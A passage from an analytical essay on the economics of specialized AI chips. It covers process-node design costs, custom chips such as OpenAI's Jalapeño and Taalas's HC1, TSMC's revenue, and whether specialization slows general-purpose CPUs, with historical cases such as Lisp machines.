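| 40 nm | $3.3 million | 0.57% |
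| 28 nm | $4.3 million | 0.25% |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | 0.10% |

A 40-nanometre chip already removes over 99 percent of the original GPU bill, so a better node can save little more. Going to 28 nanometres adds about $1 million to the design cost and saves another 0.32 percent of that bill, so it pays only if the bill exceeds $326 million. Going from 28 to 16 nanometres pays only if the bill exceeds about $2.9 billion.

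This advice suits AI chips much less well today. The GPU in the comparison was Nvidia's K20X of 2012, which lacked the 16-bit arithmetic and matrix instructions of later GPUs. A custom chip's lead over a current GPU is closer to twofold than a hundredfold, so its designers can sacrifice little of that lead by using an older node. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on GPUs, and a chip on an old node would save 20 percent of that while one on a new node would save 50 percent. The newer node would then justify up to $300 million in extra design cost.

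*Defying Moore*, a 2025 paper in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that older nodes can still compete in AI. It estimates that moving a chip from 12 to 3 nanometres would make large language models run at most 2.9 times faster. The estimate uses a version of Amdahl's law and assumes that a chip spends 64 percent of its time limited by arithmetic, 26 percent by memory bandwidth and 10 percent by delays. The newer node makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, so even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, the speedup would be only 1 / 0.26, or 3.8.

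The paper then simulates a 12-nanometre design called Galileo. One version ran a standard set of neural networks 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training.

Nobody has built these versions of Galileo, and simulations tend to leave out problems that real chips have. The larger version has 32 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so a large model would need more chips. The paper also reports that it is 3.8 times as power-efficient as the H100 in inference. But both chips are rated at 350 watts, so a 1.4-fold speedup implies only about 1.4 times as much work per rated watt. The 3.8 figure apparently relies on modelled energy use.

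The largest AI companies are moving to newer nodes despite the cost. The chairman of the design firm Alchip called 3-nanometre capacity extremely tight, according to TrendForce's *Alchip Says Key Customer's AI Chip Enters Mass Production in May*. One reason for the move is limited electricity. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) says that OpenAI is short of power for its data centres rather than money, so it wants as much computing as possible from each watt.

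### Sharing the cost of a design

A company can avoid designing the whole chip by splitting it into chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that work together in one package. A chiplet that handles connections to other chips can go into several products and stay on an older process when the rest moves to a newer one. AMD's MI455X, for example, combines twelve pieces of silicon made on 2- and 3-nanometre processes. The saving depends on how many products use the same chiplet, and the packaging adds to the cost of every unit.

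Design firms such as Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and GUC spread costs over several customers by holding the software licences for clients and working on several chips at a time. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Broadcom's custom-chip group spends $200 million to $500 million a year on design software, licensed blocks and testing hardware. A company with one chip could not justify that budget.

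The division of work is clearest for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, announced in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks.

### AI-assisted chip design

OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom, with help from OpenAI's models, took nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures are compatible because a team has to plan before starting the detailed design. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months and says Broadcom also saves time by reusing logic from other customers' chips.

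It is therefore hard to say how much time AI saved. OpenAI was more specific about area, telling Shan and colleagues that AI shrank two types of arithmetic block by 8 and 10 percent. Smaller blocks leave room for more of them and make each chip slightly better or cheaper, but they don't lower the fixed cost.

AI also makes the design software more expensive. Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate this market, said in 2024 that customers paid about 20 percent more when they renewed contracts for AI-enhanced tools. Kundojjala and colleagues say the AI features can use three to five times as much of a customer's software allowance per project, because they try hundreds of designs.

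Better tools have lowered design costs before. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* cites an estimate that a portable consumer chip cost about $40 million to design in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the improvements in tools since 1993. Nobody would have designed the chip at that price, so the main effect of the better tools was to make more complex chips possible. AI could have a similar effect. Wong and colleagues say that chips become about 50 percent more complex each year, while designers become only about 20 percent more productive.

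### Cheaper software for new chips

The evidence for savings in software is stronger. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that a team using the company's coding agent, Codex, got three outside models running well on Jalapeño within two months. On selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than existing code by human experts. These are the company's own measurements. Shan and colleagues watched some of the models run and confirmed that their scores on a mathematics test were about the same as on Nvidia chips.

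AI could greatly lower the threshold for chips that need a lot of new software. For example, if AI cut the cost of rewriting Microsoft Office to a tenth of Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $500 million, the tenfold threshold would fall from about 470,000 chips to about 71,000.

But AI can also improve the software on general-purpose chips. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write separate programs for 189 types of logic problem, at an average cost of $37 each. Including the time needed to check their answers, these programs ran about five times faster than the best of four competition-winning general programs. A user who can speed up software this cheaply has less reason to pay for a new chip.

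### The largest buyers' own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now have their own AI chips. Most of the details on use and scale in this table come from Live in the Future, which relies largely on company statements and press reports.

| Company and chip | Main use | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Training and inference | Deal to supply Anthropic with a million chips |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's cloud and Anthropic's models | Production of the third generation growing during 2026 |
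| Microsoft Maia | Inference for Azure and Copilot | A growing share of that work, though Nvidia still supplies most of Microsoft's computing |
| Meta MTIA | Ranking posts and making recommendations | Hundreds of thousands of chips |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Language model inference | First use planned for late 2026, most production in late 2027 |

These companies design their chips with other firms. According to Philpot and San Miguel, Broadcom works on Google's and OpenAI's chips, and Marvell works on Amazon's and Microsoft's. Hashrate Index reports that Broadcom has $73 billion of committed orders and an agreement to supply Google's TPUs until 2031.

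Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent. It cites projections that shipments of custom chips will grow 44.6 percent in 2026, compared with 16.1 percent for GPUs sold on the open market.

Spending billions on computing does not guarantee a good chip. Meta cancelled a training chip called Olympus, and Shan and colleagues describe Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes as unsuccessful. Meta does have hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but they mostly choose which posts and advertisements to show, a different task from running large language models. Meta says they lower the total cost of that work by 40 to 44 percent, but the saving may not apply to other tasks.

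Jalapeño has the best public test results of any new design. On three open models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated power as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan and colleagues verified the runs in its lab. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, Broadcom's chief executive claims that early samples cut the cost of inference by about half.

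Shan and colleagues consider Blackwell too easy a comparison, since Nvidia is already shipping its successor, Rubin. Jalapeño did more work per watt than Rubin but about the same amount per dollar. Its results may still improve, because it had yet to add speculative decoding, which the Rubin results used. In this method, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. However, the tests involved single requests, which are easier to handle than the long exchanges of an AI agent.

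### Avoiding Nvidia's margin

A custom chip can save its owner money even if it is no better than a GPU. Thompson and Spanuth's model leaves out this saving because it assumes that all chipmakers charge the same percentage markup. Live in the Future puts the B200's price at about $35,000. If the chip costs $6,500 to manufacture, Nvidia has about $28,500 left per chip to cover research, software, other expenses and profit.

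Suppose a company designs an equally good chip for $500 million and has it made for $6,500. It saves $28,500 on every GPU it replaces, so the design pays for itself after about 17,500 chips:

chips needed = design cost / (price of the GPU replaced − cost of the custom chip)

The company also has to pay its design partner, and Nvidia may offer twice as much performance for the same price by the time the chip is ready. The table shows the effect of each, assuming the partner's charges double the cost of the chip.

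| | Custom chip costs $6,500 | Custom chip costs $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces $35,000 of GPU | 17,500 chips | 22,700 chips |
| Replaces $17,500 of GPU | 45,500 chips | 111,000 chips |

OpenAI plans to deploy its chips at gigawatt scale. Jalapeño has a rated power of 700 watts, so even if half of a gigawatt went to cooling, networking and other equipment, the rest could power about 700,000 chips. That is several times the highest number in the table. The design cost would then be only about $700 a chip.

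Live in the Future calculates that OpenAI would recover a $500 million design cost in 24 days by halving its inference spending, which is an estimated $15 billion a year. This assumes that OpenAI moves all its inference to the new chip at once. If it moved a tenth, recovering the cost would take about eight months, on top of the time spent designing and making the chip.

Nvidia could also cut its prices. If it sold the B200 for $13,000, a custom chip that cost the same would never repay the cost of designing it. Companies may still want an alternative so that they can bargain with Nvidia or get more chips when supplies are short. Axios reports that OpenAI wanted more capacity and less dependence on Nvidia as well as lower costs.

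Custom chips are weaker evidence for the benefits of specialization than their numbers suggest, because only some of the saving comes from better engineering. The rest is money that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to replacing Nvidia's margin with Broadcom's lower one.

### How narrow a chip can be

If market size limits specialization, a larger AI market should support narrower chips. Inference offers some evidence for this. Quantum Frontier's *We wouldn't build a GPU today* cites a Deloitte estimate that inference rose from a third of AI computing in 2023 to two thirds in 2026. Over the same period, several companies developed chips mainly or only for inference. OpenAI's Jalapeño, for example, isn't for training, so the company remains highly dependent on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers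 spicy performance* (2026). But Google's first TPU was also only for inference, and the market was far smaller then, so a large market isn't always necessary.

Companies disagree about whether to divide inference further, across different kinds of chip. The first stage, processing the user's prompt, takes a lot of arithmetic, while the second, writing the answer, depends mostly on memory speed. Quantum Frontier reports that Nvidia bought the chip company Groq for $20 billion and uses its technology for part of the second stage. OpenAI uses one kind of chip for both stages. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance of work between the stages keeps changing, so a company with separate chips could end up with too many of one kind. OpenAI also kept Jalapeño general enough to run other companies' models, and its engineers have run the video game *Doom* on it.

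The startup Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, that runs a single model. It stores the weights of Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently in its circuit, so it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports a company figure of 17,000 tokens a second per user, almost ten times faster than earlier systems, and describes the chip as a technology demonstrator.

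The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the cost of running a model on Taalas's chip at $0.0075 per million tokens, a thirteenth of what the chip company Cerebras charges for the same model. Cerebras's price has to cover more than the cost of running its chips, so the difference in cost is probably smaller. Taalas also compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits, which can make a model less accurate.

A chip built for one model becomes obsolete when users move to another. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). Taalas says it can now go from a new model to working hardware in about two months. Manufacturing a chip normally takes three to four months, so Taalas presumably prepares most of the chip in advance and adds the weights at the end. That would also let it spread most of the design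 cost over many models.

The market for a popular model is probably large enough to justify adapting a chip to it. If the adaptation cost $40 million, the price of a full set of 3-nanometre masks, and made inference ten times cheaper, it would pay off once users would otherwise have spent about $44 million running the model. OpenAI's estimated annual inference bill is over 300 times that. But the model would have to stay in use long enough after the chips arrived to recover the cost. Larger models would also be harder to fit. At the HC1's density, DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight R1 would need more than 80 chips. Each would hold different weights, so Taalas would have to make a different version of the weight-storing chip layers for each one.

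## Whether specialization slows general-purpose computing

When a company moves its work to a custom chip, it buys fewer of the chips it used before. Thompson and Spanuth argue that if enough users leave CPUs this way, less money will go into improving them, and everyone who still uses them will be worse off. Their argument reverses an older theory of how technologies grow.

### Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory

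In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg tried to explain why a few inventions, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, drive growth across an economy. They called an invention a general-purpose technology if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it makes its users' own inventions more productive.

Makers and users of processors encourage each other to invest. A faster processor makes it worthwhile to write programs that older processors couldn't run, and those programs give people a reason to buy the next processor. The first computers served a few buyers with urgent needs, such as armed forces and space programmes. By 2018, over two billion PCs were in use, and Intel had spent $183 billion on research and factories in ten years.

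In the theory, both sides still invest too little, because each ignores some of the benefits to others. A bank that writes new software considers how the software will help the bank, but not how its computer purchases help pay for better processors that airlines and hospitals will also use. Similarly, a company deciding whether to replace CPUs with a chip of its own design has no reason to care about the other CPU buyers who share costs with it.

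### The fragmenting cycle

Thompson and Spanuth's fragmenting cycle has three links:

1. **Fewer people adopt.** When processors improve slowly, owners keep them longer. Americans replaced their smartphones every 23 months in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018. Other users switch to specialized chips.
2. **Financing gets harder.** A leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion in 2017. Including the cost of developing the process, the bill had been rising 13 percent a year, while chip sales grew only 5 percent a year.
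3. **Progress slows.** Chipmakers spread the higher cost over more chips by waiting longer before the next process node. CPUs then improve more slowly, which leads back to the first link.

Thompson and Spanuth compare processors with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, over a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a separate "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive several hand-operated appliances. The home motor never became the standard, and homes now contain many different motors, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 watts in a blender. Thompson and Spanuth think motors specialized because they improved more slowly than processors. If they had improved as quickly, a single design would soon have been powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan.

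The home motor example supports the claim that slow improvement leads to specialization. The fragmenting cycle also requires specialization to slow improvement, which the example doesn't show, because the motor was already improving too slowly before appliance makers chose other designs. Makers of different motors could still share better wire and magnets, much as makers of different chips share a process node.

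The evidence on processors has a similar gap. In the same years, CPUs improved more slowly, customers kept them longer, users moved to specialized chips and factories became more expensive. The end of Dennard scaling could have caused all of this, even if specialization did nothing to slow CPUs further. Thompson and Spanuth also found that Intel's fixed costs rose from 60 percent of its variable costs to over 100 percent in about a decade. These fixed costs are Intel's spending on research and factories, so the rising ratio means that Intel was investing more for each dollar it spent on making chips. This shows growing pressure on Intel's finances, but not that CPU development was already underfunded.

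### How the 2018 forecasts turned out

Twenty-five companies could make the most advanced chips around 2002. By 2016 only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries could, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on the next node. Thompson and Spanuth projected that the market would support only one such company by 2026 if sales stayed flat, or by 2032 if they grew 5 percent a year.

They don't show the full calculation, but both dates fit a simple one that starts with three makers in 2017:

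- Flat sales: 1.13⁹ ≈ 3, so after nine years costs have tripled relative to sales.
- Sales growing 5 percent a year: (1.13 / 1.05)¹⁵ ≈ 3, so the same thing takes fifteen years.

If costs triple relative to sales, a market that could support three makers can support only one.

They also projected that one new factory per node would by then cost as much per year as the industry's entire revenue. Their own figures don't lead to that result. Building a factory and developing its process together cost about $14 billion in 2017. Tripling that gives $42 billion per node, or $21 billion a year with a new node every two years, while they put leading-edge sales at up to about $100 billion a year. Thompson and Spanuth repeated the projection in the 2021 version of their article. In both versions, they argued from it that the trend couldn't continue, and they expected chipmakers to release new nodes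 much more slowly.

They were right about costs. Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) estimates that a factory with capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at TSMC's 5-nanometre node and $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometres. TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025, so the cost rose by 12 to 13 percent a year.

The forecast was wrong about sales. TSMC (2018) reported revenue of $8.49 billion for the third quarter of 2018. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's earnings call, gives $46.7 billion for the same quarter of 2026. Revenue therefore grew 24 percent a year, almost twice as fast as costs. Some of that growth came from TSMC taking business from other manufacturers, but most of the forecast's arithmetic depended on sales growing more slowly than costs.

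TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 35 percent of its expected revenue. With all operating expenses, including research, the total is about 43 percent. Intel spent almost 40 percent of its revenue on factories and research in 2017. Staying at the leading edge therefore still takes a similar share of revenue, but TSMC expects almost three times Intel's 2017 sales.

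Many of the experts Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that going beyond 7 nanometres would be worthwhile. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 69 percent of its wafer revenue from smaller nodes: 28 percent from 5 nanometres, 33 percent from 3 and 8 percent from 2.

More than one manufacturer has also survived. Samsung and Intel still compete with TSMC, and Elon Musk's Terafab project may add another leading-edge factory, although TSMC says it would have to operate any factory it shared with the project. The forecast was close for AI chips, however, since Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all of the leading-edge ones.

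New nodes are arriving more slowly. TSMC plans to start volume production on its next major node, called A14, in 2028, almost three years after 2 nanometres. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that A14 would fit close to 20 percent more transistors into the same area and run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power. Under Dennard scaling, a new node doubled the number of transistors and raised the speed by 40 percent. Wei also said that a new node now takes five to seven years to develop and bring into high-volume production. TSMC has more money than ever, so the technical difficulty of making smaller transistors explains this slowdown better than a lack of funds does.

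### Who pays for new process nodes

Thompson and Spanuth's cycle fits a company like the Intel of 2017, which mostly made its own CPUs in its factories. If customers left, Intel had less money for the next node. TSMC, by contrast, is a foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms to sell. A CPU designer that uses TSMC can move to a new node that buyers of phones and AI chips have helped to pay for.

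These buyers now spend a great deal on chips for AI. The table combines the 2026 figures with figures for a year earlier from 3dtested's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. TSMC's high-performance computing category covers AI chips and other computer processors.

| TSMC revenue, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $18.9 billion | $31.8 billion | +$12.9 billion |
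| Smartphones | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Everything else | $4.3 billion | $5.1 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Total | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion | +$13.6 billion |

High-performance computing accounted for 95 percent of the growth. That figure overstates the role of AI because the category also includes ordinary CPUs for PCs, but Wei names AI as the main source of demand.

Bajarin argues that AI is the first market large and urgent enough to pay for the newest nodes, and that without it manufacturers would have had much more trouble justifying them. If this is right, specialized chips subsidize general-purpose ones.

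The history of the 3-nanometre node complicates this. In late 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs were still made on a version of the 5-nanometre process, while Apple and MediaTek were already using 3 nanometres, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Phone buyers therefore paid for much of the early 3-nanometre production, and AI chips moved to the process once it was established.

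AI demand still supports new nodes in two other ways. TSMC normally stops adding capacity once a node reaches its planned size, but is now building several more 3-nanometre factories to meet strong demand. Profits from older nodes also help cover the high costs of newer ones in their first months. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips, which TSMC had expected to lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points. The company can accept that more easily while it earns so much from AI chips at 3 and 5 nanometres.

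CPU designers can use the new nodes, but the transistors may not be cheap. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nanometres and will cost roughly $11 on A16, a later version of TSMC's 2-nanometre technology. The second figure is the middle of a wide range from a private model. It also assumes a very large piece of silicon, which is more likely to contain a defect, so defects should add less to the cost of a CPU made from smaller chiplets. If transistors get more expensive, a new node will help CPU buyers more by saving power and raising speed than by lowering the price.

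### CPUs for AI agents

Specialization can slow the development of CPUs only if it diverts money that would otherwise have been spent on them, as Google's first TPU did. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres, so it designed the TPU instead of buying the extra servers.

Most of the hundreds of billions of dollars now spent on AI chips is new spending rather than money diverted from CPUs, because nobody would have trained a large language model on CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth concede that some tasks would take so long on a general-purpose chip that users would either run them on specialized hardware or not at all. They also count deep learning users among the "always specializers", who would have switched to specialized chips even if CPUs had kept improving quickly.

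AI has also begun to increase demand for CPUs. AI agents run programs, search databases and visit websites, and most of this work suits a CPU. AMD (2026) describes three uses for CPUs in AI data centres: running ordinary services such as databases, managing servers full of GPUs, and giving each agent a "sandbox", an isolated space where it can run code safely.

AMD has repeatedly raised its forecasts as a result. In November 2025 it expected the server CPU market to grow about 18 percent a year. In its first-quarter 2026 results, AMD (2026) raised that to more than 35 percent a year, for a market of over $120 billion by 2030. Three months later its chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke of a $220 billion server market in 2030, according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*. AMD benefits from optimistic forecasts, but its sales have grown too. GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled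 year-over-year* reports a fifth consecutive quarter of record server CPU revenue. Sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each grew by more than 70 percent in a year, so the growth extended beyond the companies that build the largest AI data centres.

Chipmakers are investing in new general-purpose processors. AMD's Venice server CPU uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and AMD estimates that the chip has 1.8 times the integer performance of its 2024 predecessor, Turin. That is a gain of about 34 percent a year over two years, compared with the roughly 25 percent a year that Flamm found for desktop throughput up to 2016. Venice can run a third more threads (separate streams of instructions) at once than Turin, so AMD's estimate implies a total gain of about 35 percent per thread. AMD also says that Venice can read data from memory 2.6 times as fast.

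These are AMD's own estimates, and programs that run on a single core will gain much less than those that can keep a very large chip busy. But AMD uses the same basic core designs in its desktop and server chips, so revenue from data centres also pays for some of the improvement in home computers.

### Competition for wafers and memory

More money from AI helps CPU buyers in the long run, but for now they have to compete with AI companies for a limited supply. Asked how demand for CPUs compared with demand for AI chips, Wei said that they all used the same leading-edge technologies and that TSMC was working with customers to divide the wafers. He described the gap between supply and demand as very large.

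TSMC's gross margin gives some idea of the cost to its customers. It was 47.4 percent in the third quarter of 2018 and 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The price of a chip is its production cost divided by one minus the gross margin:

- 2018: 1 / (1 − 0.474) = 1.9 times the production cost
- 2026: 1 / (1 − 0.664) = 3.0 times the production cost

Fuller factories and more efficient production explain part of the increase. Even so, CPU designers now pay a much higher markup than in 2018, because they depend on the same manufacturer as the AI companies.

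Memory is a more serious problem. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory in AI chips and also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles. Epoch AI reports that AI demand raised prices in all these industries in 2025. The shortage continued in 2026. *AMD posts record first-quarter results, driven by skyrocketing data center CPU demand* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that AMD expected its consumer and gaming revenue to fall the following quarter because of the cost of memory and other components, even as its server CPU sales set records.

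TSMC's Wei described the same pressure in July 2026, saying that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive markets. According to 张, Wei said in October that this was still the case and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. TSMC's smartphone revenue hardly changed over the year, while its total revenue grew by about 41 percent, though these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to memory prices.

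If fewer people buy phones and PCs, the companies that design their processors also sell fewer chips. This resembles the first step of the fragmenting cycle, but with a different cause. Thompson and Spanuth expected people to put off buying because new processors were hardly better than old ones, whereas here the price of memory deters them.

Unlike the fragmenting cycle, a shortage can also correct itself. Wei said that one memory maker had a gross margin of 86 percent, which gives it and its rivals a strong reason to build more factories. But new factories take years, and Wei expects strong demand for AI chips until 2029 or 2030, so more memory would come too late for people who can't afford a new phone in 2027.

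### Scientific computing

Thompson and Spanuth expected scientists who run simulations to be among those left behind, because they need a lot of computing but are a small market. At first, these scientists fared better than expected. Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers used specialized chips. The share among new machines then rose by about 3 percentage points a year, and in 2018, for the first time, specialized chips added more performance to the list than CPUs did. Machines that used them improved their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as machines with only CPUs. Scientists couldn't have paid for these chips alone, but they could use GPUs developed for video games and, later, AI.

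Scientists can rely on chips designed for other buyers only while those buyers want the same features. Nvidia's fastest GPUs have become slower at 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP64) since 2022, because Nvidia gave the chip area to AI hardware.

Many simulations need 64-bit numbers because they add up a huge number of small changes. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If a program adds 0.00001 to 1,000, the result is rounded back to 1,000. After a million such steps the answer should be 1,010, but the program still has 1,000. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about half a billion times closer together, so they don't have this problem.

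Programmers can partly make up for missing 64-bit hardware by building long numbers from short ones. Someone who can only multiply single digits can still multiply 12 by 34, by splitting it into (10 + 2) × (30 + 4) and adding up four simple products. The Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does the same with matrices. In one version, it works like this:

1. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, and an 8-bit integer holds 7 bits and a sign. The program therefore splits each number into eight pieces, which turns each matrix into eight matrices of 8-bit integers.
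2. Fast AI hardware multiplies the pieces of the first matrix by the pieces of the second. There are 64 possible pairs, but 28 of them affect only digits too small to matter, which leaves 36.
3. The program shifts each product to its correct place and adds them all up.

Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. If each emulated 64-bit operation takes 36 of these, the chip could do roughly 55 trillion emulated operations a second, not counting the extra work of splitting and adding. The H100's own 64-bit matrix hardware is rated at 67 trillion, so emulation gains nothing there. But on a chip with the same 8-bit speed and almost no 64-bit units, emulation would recover most of the lost speed in matrix multiplication.

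Emulation is much less useful for other calculations. A weather model, for example, spends much of its time updating each point on a grid from the points around it. This involves few large matrix multiplications, so it makes little use of the AI hardware. Its speed depends instead on memory and on ordinary 64-bit units. Nvidia's B300 can read about a trillion 64-bit numbers a second from memory but do only about 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations, so even a program that does two or three operations on each number would be limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

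Emulation also depends on AI buyers continuing to want hardware for 8-bit integers. A 4-bit integer holds only a sign and 3 bits, so each 64-bit number would have to be split into 18 pieces, and each multiplication would require 171 products. That is almost five times as many products as with 8-bit integers, but 4-bit hardware is only two or three times as fast. If chipmakers cut back 8-bit hardware in favour of shorter formats, scientists could lose much of the benefit of emulation as well.

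Scientists have alternatives. AMD still makes GPUs that are fast at 64-bit arithmetic, so the market for such chips was large enough for at least one major chipmaker to keep serving it. Many simulations are limited by memory speed and should benefit from a CPU like Venice. So far, the scientists who have lost the most are those whose programs run only on Nvidia's chips and do a lot of 64-bit arithmetic other than matrix multiplication.

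### GPUs as a general-purpose platform

GPUs have largely followed the path that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. Video game players paid for the early ones. Better chips and the CUDA programming language then attracted users in fields such as oil exploration, finance and molecular simulation, and AI developers followed. On this view, computing has moved from one general-purpose platform to another more than it has fragmented.

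Thompson and Spanuth expected later specialized chips to be narrower than GPUs. Many companies now design such chips, but most AI computing still runs on GPUs. Nvidia still dominates the AI chip market, and most of its customers share the same software.

GPUs can't replace CPUs. A GPU usually needs a CPU to run the operating system and give it work, and most software can't run on a GPU. With the growth of AI agents, companies that buy GPUs are finding that they need more CPUs as well.

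This view also fits poorly with Thompson and Spanuth's definition of a general-purpose platform, which depends on whether most users benefit when the platform improves. By that standard, GPUs have become less general since 2022, because 4-bit arithmetic helps AI developers but does almost nothing for engineers simulating jet engines. The GPU is better described as a shared platform for parallel computing, whose largest customers increasingly decide which tasks it does well.

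Specialization matters for whatever eventually replaces silicon chips. Computing has moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the next such change would be easier if most software still ran on one kind of processor, because a new technology that could run the old programs would have a huge market from the start. If users are spread across several kinds of chip, each group will have to rewrite its software before it can switch, which makes the new technology less attractive to develop. AI that writes code cheaply would reduce this obstacle for users of every kind of chip.

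## What happened to specialized chips with small or vanishing markets

Many specialized chips with few buyers failed even though they were much faster than the alternatives, as we would expect if market size decides whether a specialized chip survives. But several of the best-known failures date from before 2005, when CPUs improved so quickly that they could have overtaken a specialized chip regardless of how many buyers it had. CPUs no longer improve that quickly, so only the failures caused by weak demand are relevant today.

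### Lisp machines

AI researchers long favoured the programming language Lisp for programs that manipulate symbols and logical rules, but it ran badly on the shared computers of the 1970s. According to an insider's account, *Symbolics Lisp Machines*, fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory shared one computer with a 1 MHz processor and 2 megabytes of memory. Tom Knight, a researcher there, helped design a computer specially for Lisp. In *Symbolics, Inc*, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues reproduce his comparison of a short program whose instructions took up 576 bits on the general-purpose PDP-10 and 160 bits on Knight's machine.

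Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. began selling computers designed to run Lisp in the early 1980s, and Texas Instruments and Xerox followed. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, puts the market at $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58 percent. Many customers were building expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The US government indirectly paid for many of these machines through its "Star Wars" missile-defence programme.

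| Symbolics' revenue | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | $101.6 million | $82.1 million | $55.6 million |
| Services | $12.6 million | $21.6 million | $25.5 million |

Product sales fell 45 percent in two years, partly because demand ran out. Star Wars funding declined, and Phillips says that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. The industry analyst Harvey Newquist estimated in 1988 that the world had about 7,000 Lisp machines, possibly more than it had experienced Lisp programmers.

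Graylin and colleagues think competition from Sun's general-purpose workstations did more damage. In 1988 a Symbolics computer cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun workstation started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for development and could also run other software. The growth in Symbolics' service revenue fits this explanation, because it suggests that customers were still using Lisp when they stopped buying new Lisp machines. Symbolics also hurt itself by delivering one series of computers about a year late and another about two years late.

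By 1999, Phillips reports, Symbolics' software ran in emulation on a general-purpose processor, the DEC Alpha, about as fast as it had ever run on Symbolics' own chips. Lisp machine makers faced falling demand and fast-improving competitors at once, so Lisp machines are weak evidence that a small market is enough to make a chip fail. But Sun could also spread its development costs over buyers who didn't use Lisp, and that part of its advantage would still exist today.

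### Neural-network chips of the 1990s

Around 1990, Intel, Siemens, Philips, IBM and many smaller companies built chips for neural networks. According to Computer Architecture Today, the chips were meant for language translation, speech and image recognition, and self-driving cars.

Intel announced the ETANN, a neural network chip, in 1989. It had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 adjustable connections, and it did arithmetic with analog circuits, whose results varied with temperature and voltage. Demand for the chip never developed. The Computer History Museum mentions an attempt to use it in a missile seeker but describes neural networks at the time as almost a dead end for applications.

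Adaptive Solutions' CNAPS chip found some buyers. It had 64 simple processors that all carried out the same instruction on different data. Together they did 1.2 billion multiply-adds a second, about 1,000 times as many as the fastest workstation, according to Hammerstrom's *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*. The first systems shipped in December 1991, and one of the best-selling products was a card that sped up Adobe Photoshop. By 1996 desktop processors had become much faster, Intel was about to add parallel instructions to its own chips, and customers stopped buying CNAPS. Hammerstrom, who worked at Adaptive Solutions, blames the "silicon steam roller" of progress in general-purpose processors.

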